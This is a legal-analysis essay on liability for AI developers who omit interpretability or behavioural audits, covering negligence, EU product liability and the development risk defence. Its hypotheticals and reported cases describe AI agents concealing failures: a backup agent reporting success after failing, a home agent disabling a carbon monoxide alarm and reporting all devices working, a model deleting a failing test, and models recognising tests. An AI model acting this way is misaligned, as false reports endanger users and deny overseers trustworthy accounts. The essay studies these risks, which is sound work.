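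*The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals decision of 1932, is the classic authority on how much an industry's habits matter. Two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their masters had not heard the weather reports that led other tugs to seek shelter. Although only one tug company generally supplied its boats with receivers, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of the two tugs liable. He wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt new and available devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

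The company in the backup case therefore cannot win merely by showing that its competitors also omitted an interpretability audit. But Hand also noted that an adequate receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable. An SAE search is new and available, at least to a company with the model's weights, but its reliability is the point in dispute.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L. Since an audit catches only some tendencies, and other tests may catch them too, its benefit has to be reduced accordingly:

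B < Δd · P · L

Here Δd is the increase in the chance of catching the tendency before release, compared with the tests the company already runs. Suppose a model's hidden tendency has a 10 per cent chance of costing customers $200 million, an expected loss of $20 million. On the class of AuditBench models where white-box tools did best, they raised the agent's success by 6.7 percentage points over plain chat. At that rate, an audit would be worth up to 0.067 × $20 million = $1.34 million. On the hardest class, no tool added more than 2.1 points, which gives a limit of $420,000. Reasonable care would require a $1 million audit in the first case but not in the second.

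If the model serves ten times as many customers and the possible loss is $2 billion, both limits rise tenfold and the audit is worth its price in either case. The inequality therefore favours auditing more strongly for large developers than for small ones. False alarms weaken the case for an audit, because each one adds the cost of an investigation and perhaps a delayed release. A court would also have to decide whether rates from planted behaviours in Llama models apply to a commercial model. And if the company already uses scaffolded prompting, the most successful method in AuditBench, a white-box tool may add almost nothing.

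### Expert knowledge, testing and alternative designs

*Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973) concerned an insulation worker who had become fatally ill from asbestos. The federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. Under this standard, a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its product in proportion to the danger, without waiting for others to warn of it.

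This rule expects knowledge close to the state of science but requires only reasonable precautions. An AI company would be presumed to know the published work on evaluation awareness and on models that report success after a failure. It could not excuse itself by saying its safety team had not read a competitor's system card. That supports a duty to test for false reports, which any method that works would satisfy. If questioning the model and comparing its reports with actual results would find the problem, *Borel* does not require an attribution graph.

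*Borel* concerned missing warnings, and failure to warn may be a simpler claim for the customer. By April 2026, Anthropic had published a case in which a model deleted a failing test and reported success. A company that sold a similar model after that date could have told its customers to check backups themselves. Such a warning costs almost nothing and does not require anyone to read the model's activations.

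Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability, an influential 1998 summary of American law, the test for a design defect is whether a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The alternative need not have been on the market if an expert can show it was practical. Some states use other tests, and courts have not fully settled when software counts as a product.

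An audit fits this test poorly because it examines a design rather than being one. The customer would have to describe the model or product the company should have sold instead. One possibility is the same model after further training to correct the fault, which an audit might have prompted. Another is a probe that monitors the model for signs of deception as it runs, but the customer's expert would need to know how often the probe fails. The most convincing alternative is probably an ordinary program that restores a few files from the backup and compares them with the originals. It would have prevented this loss whatever the model's activations contained, so the customer might win the design claim without mentioning interpretability.

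### Whether one developer's practice can bind the others

Suppose the company in the backup case competes with Anthropic and released its model in the autumn of 2026. The customer could point out that Anthropic had by then been using white-box methods on its models for a year and had recommended such audits as standard. In *The T.J. Hooper*, one tug company's practice was enough to show that a precaution was available. The customer could add that merely questioning a model can miss a concealed tendency, that a company able to train a frontier model can afford to examine it, and that open-source software exists for some of the methods.

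The company would answer that Anthropic's use of a method does not show how often the method is right, and that the July 2026 system card gives no error rates for the NLA procedure. If all developers had to run such audits, some would delay harmless models because of false alarms like those in the sandbagging game, and others would release harmful models because nothing suspicious appeared. Money spent on SAEs also could not go to better prompting.

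Anthropic's own policy proposals give the company some help. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" as a standard for third-party tests. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, including loss of control. The committee quotes a passage on independent evaluation from Anthropic's accompanying framework that would give evaluators access to the most capable models, unredacted risk reports and answers to their questions. The passage does not mention white-box methods or ask legislators to require interpretability-based audits of all developers, although Anthropic has the longest public record of such audits.

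The company's argument is persuasive for SAE searches and NLAs, but it goes too far if it means that a duty always requires a known error rate. Nobody knows how many hidden tendencies black-box tests miss in released models either, so a court that insisted on a known error rate would excuse developers from looking for hidden tendencies at all. It makes more sense to ask whether a method finds things that simpler tests miss, in a fair comparison on models whose hidden tendencies someone already knows.

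By that measure, a developer that offers a model that can help with cyberattacks and doesn't screen requests would struggle to defend itself, because misuse probes have known error rates and cost very little. There is a weaker but reasonable case for investigating unspoken evaluation awareness when a developer relies on behavioural tests that its model often recognises. Anthropic's steering experiments showed that such tests can make a model look somewhat safer than it is. The comparisons so far do not support a duty to run a general SAE search.

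Anthropic's position would differ slightly if it skipped its usual procedure for one model and that model caused harm. American courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would penalise companies for setting ambitious rules. Anthropic would still have to explain why it thought the procedure worthwhile for earlier models but not for this one.

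Error rates also matter when the customer tries to prove that the omission caused the loss. An American civil claimant normally has to show that the audit would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Even on their easiest class of AuditBench models, agents with white-box tools succeeded slightly less than half the time, while scaffolded text completion did much better on its own easiest class. On these results, the customer would again have a stronger claim over missing black-box tests.

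The customer's expert could try to replace the averages with direct evidence by obtaining the model through the court and running the omitted audit on it. She would already know that backups were the problem, which the company's auditors would not have known before release, so the company could ask for the audit to be repeated by a team that has not been told about the case. In federal court, the judge would also examine whether her method is reliable enough to present to a jury. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have considered factors including a technique's known or potential error rate and whether standards exist for its use. A probe tested on held-back examples could meet these conditions, but an NLA's sentence about what the model was "thinking" when it wrote "completed" probably would not.

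## The state of scientific knowledge as a measure in product liability

In the European Union, the customer in the backup case might not have to prove that the company was careless. EU product liability is *strict*, which means a manufacturer must compensate the victims of a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Scientific knowledge matters again in the defence, because the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect.

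### A defence for unknown dangers

The EU's first product liability directive dates from 1985. Under Article 7(e), a producer was not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*. A typical example is a drug with a side effect that no scientist could have detected when the first packs went on sale.

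Supporters of the defence argue that insurers can't price a danger nobody knows about, and that without it companies would keep useful products off the market. Critics answer that a victim is even less able to prepare for an unknown danger. They also point out that the maker of thalidomide, the drug whose victims helped bring about the directive, might have been able to use the defence.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules but keeps the defence in Article 11(1)(e). To use it, a manufacturer must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The directive also settles an old dispute by listing software as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

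The Commission had also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Actu-Juridique's *La nouvelle directive sur les produits défectueux* concludes that, at EU level, product liability law alone will govern the civil liability of AI developers.

### National laws and exclusions of the defence

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive in national law. The new rules cover products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither directive, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

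A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the Federal Law Gazette published Germany's new Product Liability Act on 27 October 2026 and that it applies from 9 December. The act is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989 and also covers manufacturers of AI systems, according to the Bundestag's summary of the bill, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

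France does not seem to have followed by the end of November. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a survey dated 3 November, lists France and Spain among 13 states that had reported no significant progress. It counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but leaves out the German statute. On 25 November, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* listed a new French bill on several fields of EU law. The bill's title mentions consumer matters but not product liability, and even if the bill contains the new rules, they are not yet law.

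In a country that misses the deadline, a customer generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as the wording allows. In France, the Civil Code would still provide the development risk defence, which it has long excluded only for products derived from the human body.

Under Article 18, states can exclude the defence in two ways. A state that already holds producers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg had such rules for all products under the 1985 directive. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products, justify it on public interest grounds and keep it proportionate. It must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

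According to Eversheds Sutherland, Hungary has restricted the defence for pharmaceuticals. A state could try to do the same for certain AI systems, but it could not newly abolish the defence for all products.

### The researcher in Manchuria

Under the British Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission complained that this wording turned strict liability back into a test of reasonable care. In the leading judgment on the defence, *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*, case C-300/95, the European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint on 29 May 1997 because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the Act in that way.

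The judges nevertheless set a demanding standard. The producer must prove that the defect could not have been discovered with objective knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge". This applies "without any restriction as to the industrial sector concerned", so a producer cannot defend itself by pointing to its industry's usual practice. What the particular producer knew is also irrelevant, because the court presumed that a producer is informed. Proving that hardly any competitor used the detection method would therefore not help the company in the backup case.

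The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, had illustrated this by comparing two researchers. One works at an American university and publishes in an international English-language journal. The other does similar research in Manchuria and publishes it in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it unrealistic to hold a European producer responsible for knowing about the Manchurian article.

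Research on AI models is rarely that obscure. Most of the relevant papers and system cards are in English and free to read online. The test does not depend on how much of this research a company's staff managed to read, even if nobody could keep up with all of it.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because competitors cannot draw on a detection tool that a developer keeps to itself. The developer could hardly claim that a defect in its model was undiscoverable if its own tool would have found it, but a competitor whose model had the same defect might still make that claim.

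Tesauro also wrote that the most advanced knowledge need not be the majority view. In his opinion, a single expert's warning can be enough to make a danger foreseeable. AI developers could then rarely rely on the defence, since researchers have speculated about nearly every way a model might go wrong. But an advocate general's opinion does not bind later courts, and a judge could reasonably require the warning to have some scientific support. A published experiment in which a model concealed a failure would meet that requirement much more easily than a thought experiment.

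### Known dangers that no test can find

On 9 May 1995, Germany's Federal Supreme Court ruled that the development risk defence does not cover a known danger just because nobody can tell which individual products are affected. A reusable bottle of mineral water had exploded and injured a nine-year-old girl, apparently because of a very fine crack in the glass. Bottlers knew that such bottles could crack and burst, so the court refused to apply the defence even if no inspection could have found that crack.

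The English High Court took a similar view in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case brought by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. According to passages of the judgment in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, the claimants relied on the British Act and did not treat the directive as directly enforceable. Doctors had known since the 1970s that blood could carry an unidentified form of hepatitis, but for part of the relevant period they had no test for it. Mr Justice Burton held the authority liable, reasoning that a producer that knows of a danger, or should know of it from accessible sources, supplies the product at its own risk.

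Courts elsewhere have disagreed. In 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for a transfusion that carried HIV, because the available tests could not detect the virus in the donor's blood. Australian judges also accepted it, under a similar statute, in a case about oysters contaminated with hepatitis A. English judges have since rejected parts of Burton's reasoning in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), although they mainly criticised how he defined a defect. The European Court of Justice has not settled the conflict.

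The comparison with AI is imperfect because individual bottles and blood donations differ, while every copy of a model has the same weights. A hidden tendency is therefore in every copy, which makes it look more like a design defect than a stray faulty item. One could also argue that training went wrong the way a production run does, since the developer never intended the tendency. The classification matters in Germany, where the bottle ruling excluded stray faulty items from the defence but not design defects.

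### The airbag ruling

The Federal Supreme Court considered the defence again on 16 June 2009, in a ruling (VI ZR 107/08) reproduced in DGUV's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). A BMW driver said that two side airbags had gone off when he drove through a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, that they injured his carotid artery, and that he later had a stroke. The lower court dismissed his claim. Its expert had said that carmakers could prevent such misfires by fitting ultrasonic sensors around the car, but the court considered this costly and beyond the state of the art.

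The Federal Supreme Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It held that a manufacturer must take the design measures possible according to the newest state of science and technology. The judges warned against equating this standard with industry custom, because a whole industry can lag behind technical development. They suspected that the lower court had made this mistake.

The phrase is almost the same as the one for the highest Kalkar level, but the standard is less strict than it sounds. A measure counts as possible only if, according to established expert knowledge, a solution is available that works in practice. In general, a safer alternative must be ready for series production. The court said expressly that a manufacturer need not adopt safety concepts that are still on the drawing board or in trials. *Haftung des Autoherstellers für eine „brandgefährliche“ Standheizung*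 (Spitzer 2010) documents an Austrian case, about a fire-prone parking heater, that uses the same formula about the newest knowledge and industry custom.

The measure must also be reasonable. The court listed production costs, sales prospects, consumer habits and the ratio of cost to benefit as factors, and it expected more of a manufacturer when lives are at risk than when only property is. If no design can remove the danger, the manufacturer has to weigh the risks against the benefits and decide whether it may sell the product. A manufacturer that may sell the product generally has to warn users of dangers they would not otherwise know about. Where health is at stake, a serious suspicion of danger is enough to require a warning.

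The Federal Supreme Court also ruled on the development risk defence. The lower court had accepted that BMW did not know of the danger in this car until 3 August 2000, when it received a federal study of 692 accidents with suspected airbag faults. By then the car was already on the road. The Federal Supreme Court held that the test was whether knowledge of the danger had been objectively accessible, so the date on which BMW received the study was irrelevant. The relevant danger was the general risk of the chosen design, not the specific fault in the claimant's car.

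BMW knew about the general risk anyway, because it had recalled an earlier model in 1999 after side airbags misfired. It believed that new software had solved the problem, but the court held that a mistaken belief of this kind does not make a known danger undiscoverable. An AI company would be in a similar position if it noticed that its model reported false successes, trained it to stop and wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

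### How broadly to describe the danger

The outcome of a dispute about an AI model could depend on how broadly the court describes the danger. If the danger is that AI models sometimes deceive their users, the development risk defence fails, because this was common knowledge among researchers well before 2026. The defence may succeed if the danger is that this particular model hides failed backups when the customer seems satisfied, since that may have been unknown to everyone until the accident.

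Eversheds Sutherland describe the test as specific to the product and the defect, which favours the narrow description. The airbag ruling favours a broader one, but it doesn't support treating all AI deception as a single danger. The judges looked at a particular restraint system in one series of cars, and at a predecessor with the same problem. A comparable description for the backup case would be that models which carry out software tasks may report a failed task as successful. Anthropic had documented such behaviour by April 2026, so a company that released its model after that would struggle to call the danger unknown.

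If the court accepts this description, the quality of interpretability tools hardly matters to the defence, because the company would lose even if every existing probe and SAE had missed the tendency. White-box methods matter much more when nobody has described the kind of tendency that caused the harm. The defence then depends on whether a search with the available methods could have revealed the tendency.

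### What could be discovered and what must be done

A safety duty sets out what a company must do before it sells a product, whereas the development risk defence depends on what anyone could have found out, whether or not the company had to look for it. An audit method that is still in trials can therefore defeat the defence before any company has a duty to use it. Strict liability is meant to make the company liable in such a case, even though it did nothing wrong.

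The table compares the defence with the design duty as the airbag ruling describes it.

| | Development risk defence | Design duty |
|---|---|---|
| What the court examines | Whether the danger was discoverable | Whether the manufacturer left out a necessary and reasonable measure |
| Maturity of the method | Accessible research can be enough | The solution must work in practice |
| Cost | No part of the test | Part of the test |
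| Industry custom | No excuse | No excuse |
| Who has to prove it | The manufacturer, that the danger was undiscoverable | The claimant, that the product is defective |

Doubts about a tool help opposite sides in these two disputes. If the customer argues that the company should have run an SAE search, the doubtful evidence for SAEs helps the company. If the company invokes the defence, it must prove that the available methods could not have revealed the defect, so uncertainty about whether an SAE would have found it helps the customer.

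Neither the directive nor the judgments state how reliable a method must be for a defect to count as "discoverable". If a published method finds a tendency in 30 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of finding it at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, and the customer's expert could fairly call the defect discoverable.

But suppose the method also raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of runs on harmless models. The probability of at least one false alarm in ten runs would then be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The developer could conclude very little from a single alarm without another test to confirm it. A sensible reading of the standard is that the available knowledge must allow investigators to recognise the defect as well as produce a signal that might point to it.

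The company's best evidence would probably be a blind audit of the model as it was at the time, using the best methods accessible then. If several competent teams found nothing, the company would have a serious argument that the defect was undiscoverable, provided the danger was also unknown in general. The defence would be very difficult to sustain if one team found the defect.

### Knowledge that arrives after the release

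Under the 1985 directive, the relevant knowledge was what existed when the product was put into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 directive also includes knowledge from the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. Article 4 defines this control to include the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers will usually retain control for as long as it offers the model.

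For example, a company releases a model in February 2027, researchers publish a way to detect its hidden tendency in October, and the model causes harm in December. The October paper would not count under the old rule because it appeared after the release, but it would count under the new rule because the company could have used the method while it still controlled the model. Actu-Juridique argues that the defence loses its force once a defect becomes scientifically detectable during the period of control.

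The company could still argue that it may choose the earlier date, because the article mentions the time of release "or" the period of control. That reading would remove most of the added words' effect, so a court will probably prefer Actu-Juridique's. The directive does not specify how quickly a manufacturer must react to a new publication.

Two other provisions affect models that change after release. If a defect is caused by software within the manufacturer's control or by a missing safety update, Article 11(2) removes the defence that the defect arose only after the sale. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a developer's old model is not defective merely because its new one produces deceptive answers less often.

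### Evidence from the company's files

A customer usually can't examine a commercial model's activations or read the company's internal audit records. Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must, at her request, order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can require the company to present complicated material in an understandable form.

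Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, which describes the draft of the German statute, lists design records, testing materials and monitoring data as evidence that such an order may cover. The company may even have to create documents by compiling information it already has. In the backup case, these could include the number of transcripts an SAE flagged, the controls the auditors ran and the leads they abandoned, which developers often leave out of their system cards.

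Article 9 lets a court order a company to compile existing information, but it does not obviously require the company to run new experiments for the lawsuit, such as training a probe for deception. The claimant could ask for access to the model so that her own expert can audit it, but the weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. A court might find full access disproportionate and appoint a neutral expert instead.

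According to A&O Shearman, German courts can now have an expert examine confidential material such as source code or training data, and at first only the other side's lawyers may see the results. The Bundestag also extended disclosure to third parties. A court could therefore order an outside evaluator or a supplier of interpretability tools to hand over evidence, although third parties may refuse to reveal their trade secrets.

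Disclosure could tempt a company to avoid audits, because a company that never looks inside its model has no embarrassing records to hand over. The objective standard of the development risk defence limits this temptation, since a company can't rely on ignorance it could have avoided by reading the literature. An audit that found nothing may also be useful evidence for the company. But if a company finds a warning sign and releases the model anyway, its audit record would give the claimant stronger evidence than any outside expert could provide.

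Article 10 creates *presumptions*, which let a court treat a fact as established unless the defendant disproves it. The court presumes that the product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. A false backup report might qualify as an obvious malfunction once the customer discovers it. A breach of Article 55 of the AI Act would help her only if the court regarded that article as a product safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.

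Another presumption deals with technical complexity. The court must presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving it. The internal workings of a large language model could plausibly create such difficulties. The claimant's expert would then not need an attribution graph that traces the false report to a particular internal state. Evidence that the model often reports success after an error could be enough.

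Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which would make this presumption easier to obtain. The firm treats this as within national discretion, but Article 3 bars member states from adopting stricter or looser rules than the directive's unless the directive allows it, and Article 10 does not. A defendant in either country could therefore challenge the wording.

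The presumptions help the customer prove that the model was defective, and the company may try to disprove them. They do not affect the development risk defence, which the company must prove in any case.

### Whose losses the directive covers

The directive compensates only natural persons, though an insurer that has taken over their claim or a body acting on their behalf can also sue. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies, and the company cannot limit its liability through its terms of service.

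The rule on data is narrower than the rule on property. Article 6 covers data only if they are not used for professional purposes, and a recital confirms that even partly professional use rules out compensation. Eversheds Sutherland describe the rule as covering data "not used exclusively for professional purposes", but Article 6 omits the word "exclusively" for data. The customer in the backup case could recover nothing under the directive if the lost records were business accounts. If they were family photographs and private letters, she could claim the cost of restoring them, and compensation for the distress only where national law allows it.

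Many harms from language models fall outside the directive. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives the example of bad career advice from a chatbot, which causes neither injury nor damage to property. An AI system that steers a car into a wall is much more clearly covered.

A business customer can still sue under contract law or ordinary tort law, which the directive leaves in place. In Germany, scientific knowledge would also matter in a tort claim, because the airbag ruling applies the same test of discoverability. The customer would have to show that the loss of her records violated a right that tort law protects, such as property.

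### The model, the application and the company that changes them

The company in the backup case sells a complete product, so it is clearly the manufacturer, but many AI products combine the work of several companies. For example, a small firm might build a backup assistant on a large developer's model, which it reaches over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* reports that a recital treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, but the directive does not mention models separately. A model is a set of weights that can't be used without further software, so one could dispute whether it is itself a product.

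For a commercial model inside an application, the answer may not matter much. The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, including a digital service that the product needs to work. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component caused the defect and was integrated with that manufacturer's consent. A customer of the small firm could therefore sue both the firm and the model's developer, and either might have to pay the whole amount. If the developer is outside the EU, the customer may also be able to sue its importer or authorised representative.

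The developer can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the application's design or from the small firm's instructions. Suppose the firm told the model never to alarm customers with error messages. An audit of the original model might find no tendency to hide failures, because the tendency appears only under that instruction. White-box evidence could help divide responsibility, but an experiment that removes the instruction and counts the false reports would be cheaper and easier to explain to a judge.

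Computer Weekly notes that if a company further trains an AI system on its own data, this could count as a substantial modification and make the company liable as a manufacturer. The company would then need its own evidence about the modified model, because the original developer's audit covers weights that are no longer in the product.

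## Applying the scientific-knowledge standard to three developers

An invented case shows how much a developer's own audit matters under this standard. In January 2027, a company starts selling a home-control agent, an AI system that runs the heating, locks and alarms in private homes. One resident's carbon monoxide alarm has a faulty sensor and sounds every night. The agent switches it off, then writes in its morning summary that all safety devices are working. In June her boiler leaks carbon monoxide, no alarm sounds, and she suffers lasting brain damage. The model already tended to conceal such actions when the company released it.

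Suppose three developers each sold an agent that did this. Developer A had run no interpretability-based audit. Developer B had run one, had seen SAE features labelled as concealment activate while the agent wrote its summaries, and released the agent anyway. Developer C had run one and found nothing. Each developer trained its own model and runs it on its own servers. The injured residents sue in an EU country that has implemented the 2024 directive and kept the development risk defence.

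The residents should have little trouble proving a defect. A false safety report is probably an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would presume a defect. The Product Liability Directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which fits an agent sold partly to keep a home safe. The fault in the alarm does not help the developers, because a third party's contribution does not reduce their liability. A resident's own negligence can reduce it, for instance if she ignored monthly reminders to press the alarm's test button.

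C might argue that its product can't be defective because a careful search found nothing. Mr Justice Burton rejected that kind of argument in his ruling on infected transfusions. According to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001), he held that whether a producer could have avoided the harmful feature is irrelevant to whether the product is defective. Later English judges disagreed with parts of his approach, but if a court follows him, the audits matter only to the defence, which each developer has to prove.

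### Developer A: no audit

A's lawyers would argue that the published tools were too unreliable for anyone to have discovered the tendency. In AuditBench, agents with white-box tools failed more than half the time even on the class of models where they did best, and those agents knew that every model had something to find. Nobody had published a test of such tools on home-control agents.

The resident's expert would answer that an unreliable method can still find a particular defect, and that the defence does not limit the search to white-box methods. Developer A could have simulated a house with a faulty alarm and compared each morning's summary with the alarm's actual state. If the agent concealed the shutdown on one simulated night in twenty, 100 independent simulations would have had about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of revealing it at least once. A false summary also needs much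 less interpretation than an active feature.

A's best reply is that the model may have behaved well because it recognised the simulation as a test. This is a serious argument, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its tests. But A would have to show that this happened, and it has no records because it never checked. It could still look for evidence by commissioning an audit of the release version, unless it has deleted the weights to save storage.

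### Open papers, private tools and closed weights

A would also dispute whose knowledge counts. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice required the relevant knowledge to be accessible but left national courts to resolve the difficulties this condition raises. Burton read the example of the researcher in Manchuria as covering unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory. On his reading, if only a competitor's private SAE could have revealed the tendency, A and C can still call it undiscoverable.

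System cards are harder to classify, because a developer may publish a finding and keep the tool private. Every other developer can learn of the danger from a card that describes concealment in one model. But the card is weaker evidence that they could have detected concealment themselves, because they may lack the training data, settings and labels needed to rebuild the tool. The resident's expert could strengthen her case by rebuilding the tool from the published description alone.

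Developer A might add that no scientist outside the company could have discovered anything about its model, because the weights are secret. If a court accepted this, developers could secure the defence by keeping their weights secret. The directive does not address the point, but a sensible test is whether a competent person with the published methods and the developer's own access could have found the defect. Developer A had the weights, so their secrecy should not support its defence.

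The language barrier in the Manchurian example also matters less now. Izquierdo Grau points out in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024) that machine translation makes it harder to plead ignorance of foreign research.

### Developer B: a warning before release

B would struggle to show that the defect was undiscoverable, because its auditors saw a sign of the tendency that caused the accident. On a literal reading of the standard, B could argue that this sign doesn't count, because the court must consider objective, accessible knowledge rather than what the producer happened to know, and nobody outside B had access to the auditors' reading. Few judges would accept this argument, since it would be odd to let a company call a defect undiscoverable after discovering it.

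B has a better argument, which is that the feature's activation was ambiguous, so B did not know of a defect. A concealment feature can be active because the model is processing text about a burglar, or because it is considering a cover-up and rejecting it. In Anthropic's experiment with the unsafe-code feature, both strengthening and weakening the feature reduced the unwanted behaviour.

Whether this succeeds depends on what B did next. If its engineers simulated 200 faulty alarms, found that all 200 summaries were truthful and recorded why they dismissed the warning, B can at least argue that the available methods did not allow anyone to recognise the defect. If they simply released the product, the resident can argue that an inexpensive experiment would have revealed the defect. The defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, and having both a lead and an available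 way to check it comes very close to showing that it could.

B's records would also be central to the lawsuit. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* warns that turning technical material into documents a non-specialist judge can follow takes time and money, and may expose trade secrets. A court could easily misread a list of features with labels such as "concealment", so B has an interest in explaining the labels thoroughly, even if it would prefer not to disclose them.

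### Developer C: a clean audit

C audited its model, as one would want a developer to do, and can offer the audit as evidence that a competent search did not reveal the tendency. The resident will answer that one failed search does little to prove that no search could have succeeded. The SAE may have had no feature for the relevant concept, another feature may have absorbed that concept, or the auditors may never have included a faulty alarm in their transcripts. If C used an SAE but not scaffolded prompting, it also did not use the most successful method in AuditBench.

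Burton discusses two cases with opposite outcomes in *A vs National Blood Authority Judgement* (2001). A German bottler had run seven different inspections using the latest technology, but lost after one of its mineral water bottles exploded. In the Dutch case, the blood supplier estimated the risk of HIV from a transfusion at one in a million. The Amsterdam court found the blood defective because the public could expect it to be free of HIV, but accepted the supplier's defence.

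C resembles the Dutch supplier only if no accessible method would have detected its model's tendency. The supplier could explain that its test missed the virus because the donor had caught it too recently. C has no comparable explanation. It would have to show why every accessible method would have failed, and interpretability research rarely supports such a claim.

C's audit can also become outdated. C still controls the model after release, and the wording of the defence leaves some doubt about whether knowledge from that period counts. The recitals in the final text from the Council of the European Union (2024) do not settle this, because one mentions only the period of control and another also mentions the moment of release. On the stricter reading, C would have to keep up with new methods until the accident in June. If researchers published a better test in March, an audit from the previous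 December would no longer be enough.

Izquierdo Grau goes further and concludes from the Commission's 2022 proposal that a manufacturer apparently cannot use the defence while a digital product is within its control. The adopted wording does not require this, because it expressly covers the case where the state of knowledge was never enough to discover the defect during the period of control. But his conclusion will often be right in practice, because each additional month of control gives researchers more time to find a way to detect the defect.

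### The expert who knows where to look

After the accident, the resident's expert knows that the model conceals disabled alarms. She can collect the relevant summaries, compare their activations with those for truthful summaries, and search for a feature that separates the two. She will very probably find one, because if an SAE has 100,000 features and each meaningless feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing her statistical threshold, about 100 meaningless features will pass by chance.

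Even if a feature really represents concealment, the expert has shown only that the information was in the model. The developer's auditors would have had to pick it out from thousands of other features without knowing that alarms mattered. Kamin and Rachlinski demonstrated the general problem of hindsight in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, a 1995 experiment about a city deciding whether to guard against a flood. Three quarters of the participants who judged the decision in advance thought the flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who knew that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to have taken it.

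A blind audit, as in the backup case, can reduce hindsight bias if the court sets strict conditions. A neutral expert could mix the release version of the model with several harmless models and several with other faults, and give them all to teams that know nothing about the accident. The teams would use only methods that were accessible by the relevant date, and would decide beforehand what counts as an alarm. Any AI agents they use as investigators should have finished training before the accident, since a newer agent's training data may include news reports about it.

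Such a trial could help or hurt all three developers. A single success among twenty teams would be the hardest result to judge, because it could reflect skill or luck.

### Whether concealment is already a known danger

The residents may not need any of this evidence. They can argue that concealment by AI agents was a known danger in January 2027, so the defence fails for all three developers whatever an audit could have shown. Anthropic's published transcripts of cover-ups, the German bottle ruling and Burton's judgment would all support this argument.

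Burton identified two readings of the defence. On the first, the producer must show that no accessible information anywhere had identified the problem. On the second, the producer need only show that no information would have allowed it to find a known problem in the particular product. Burton chose the first reading. Developers A and C need the second, and they can cite the Dutch judgment for it.

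They can also object that the danger is described too generally. In the transfusion case, both sides agreed that the defect was infection with hepatitis C, and doctors knew that between 1 and 3 per cent of British blood carried it. "AI agents sometimes conceal things" is vaguer, and nobody knows how many released models have the tendency. If such a general warning is enough, almost any harmful behaviour by an AI system counts as a known danger, and the whole industry loses the defence.

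Izquierdo Grau would welcome that result. He argues that unpredictability is inherent in products that contain AI, so producers cannot treat it as an unknown risk. His argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after the sale, and his main example is a self-driving car. It applies less well here, because the tendency to conceal was in the model from the start. The legislators also kept the defence while expressly including software, and they let member states exclude the defence for specific categories of products. They would hardly have given states that choice if the defence never applied to AI.

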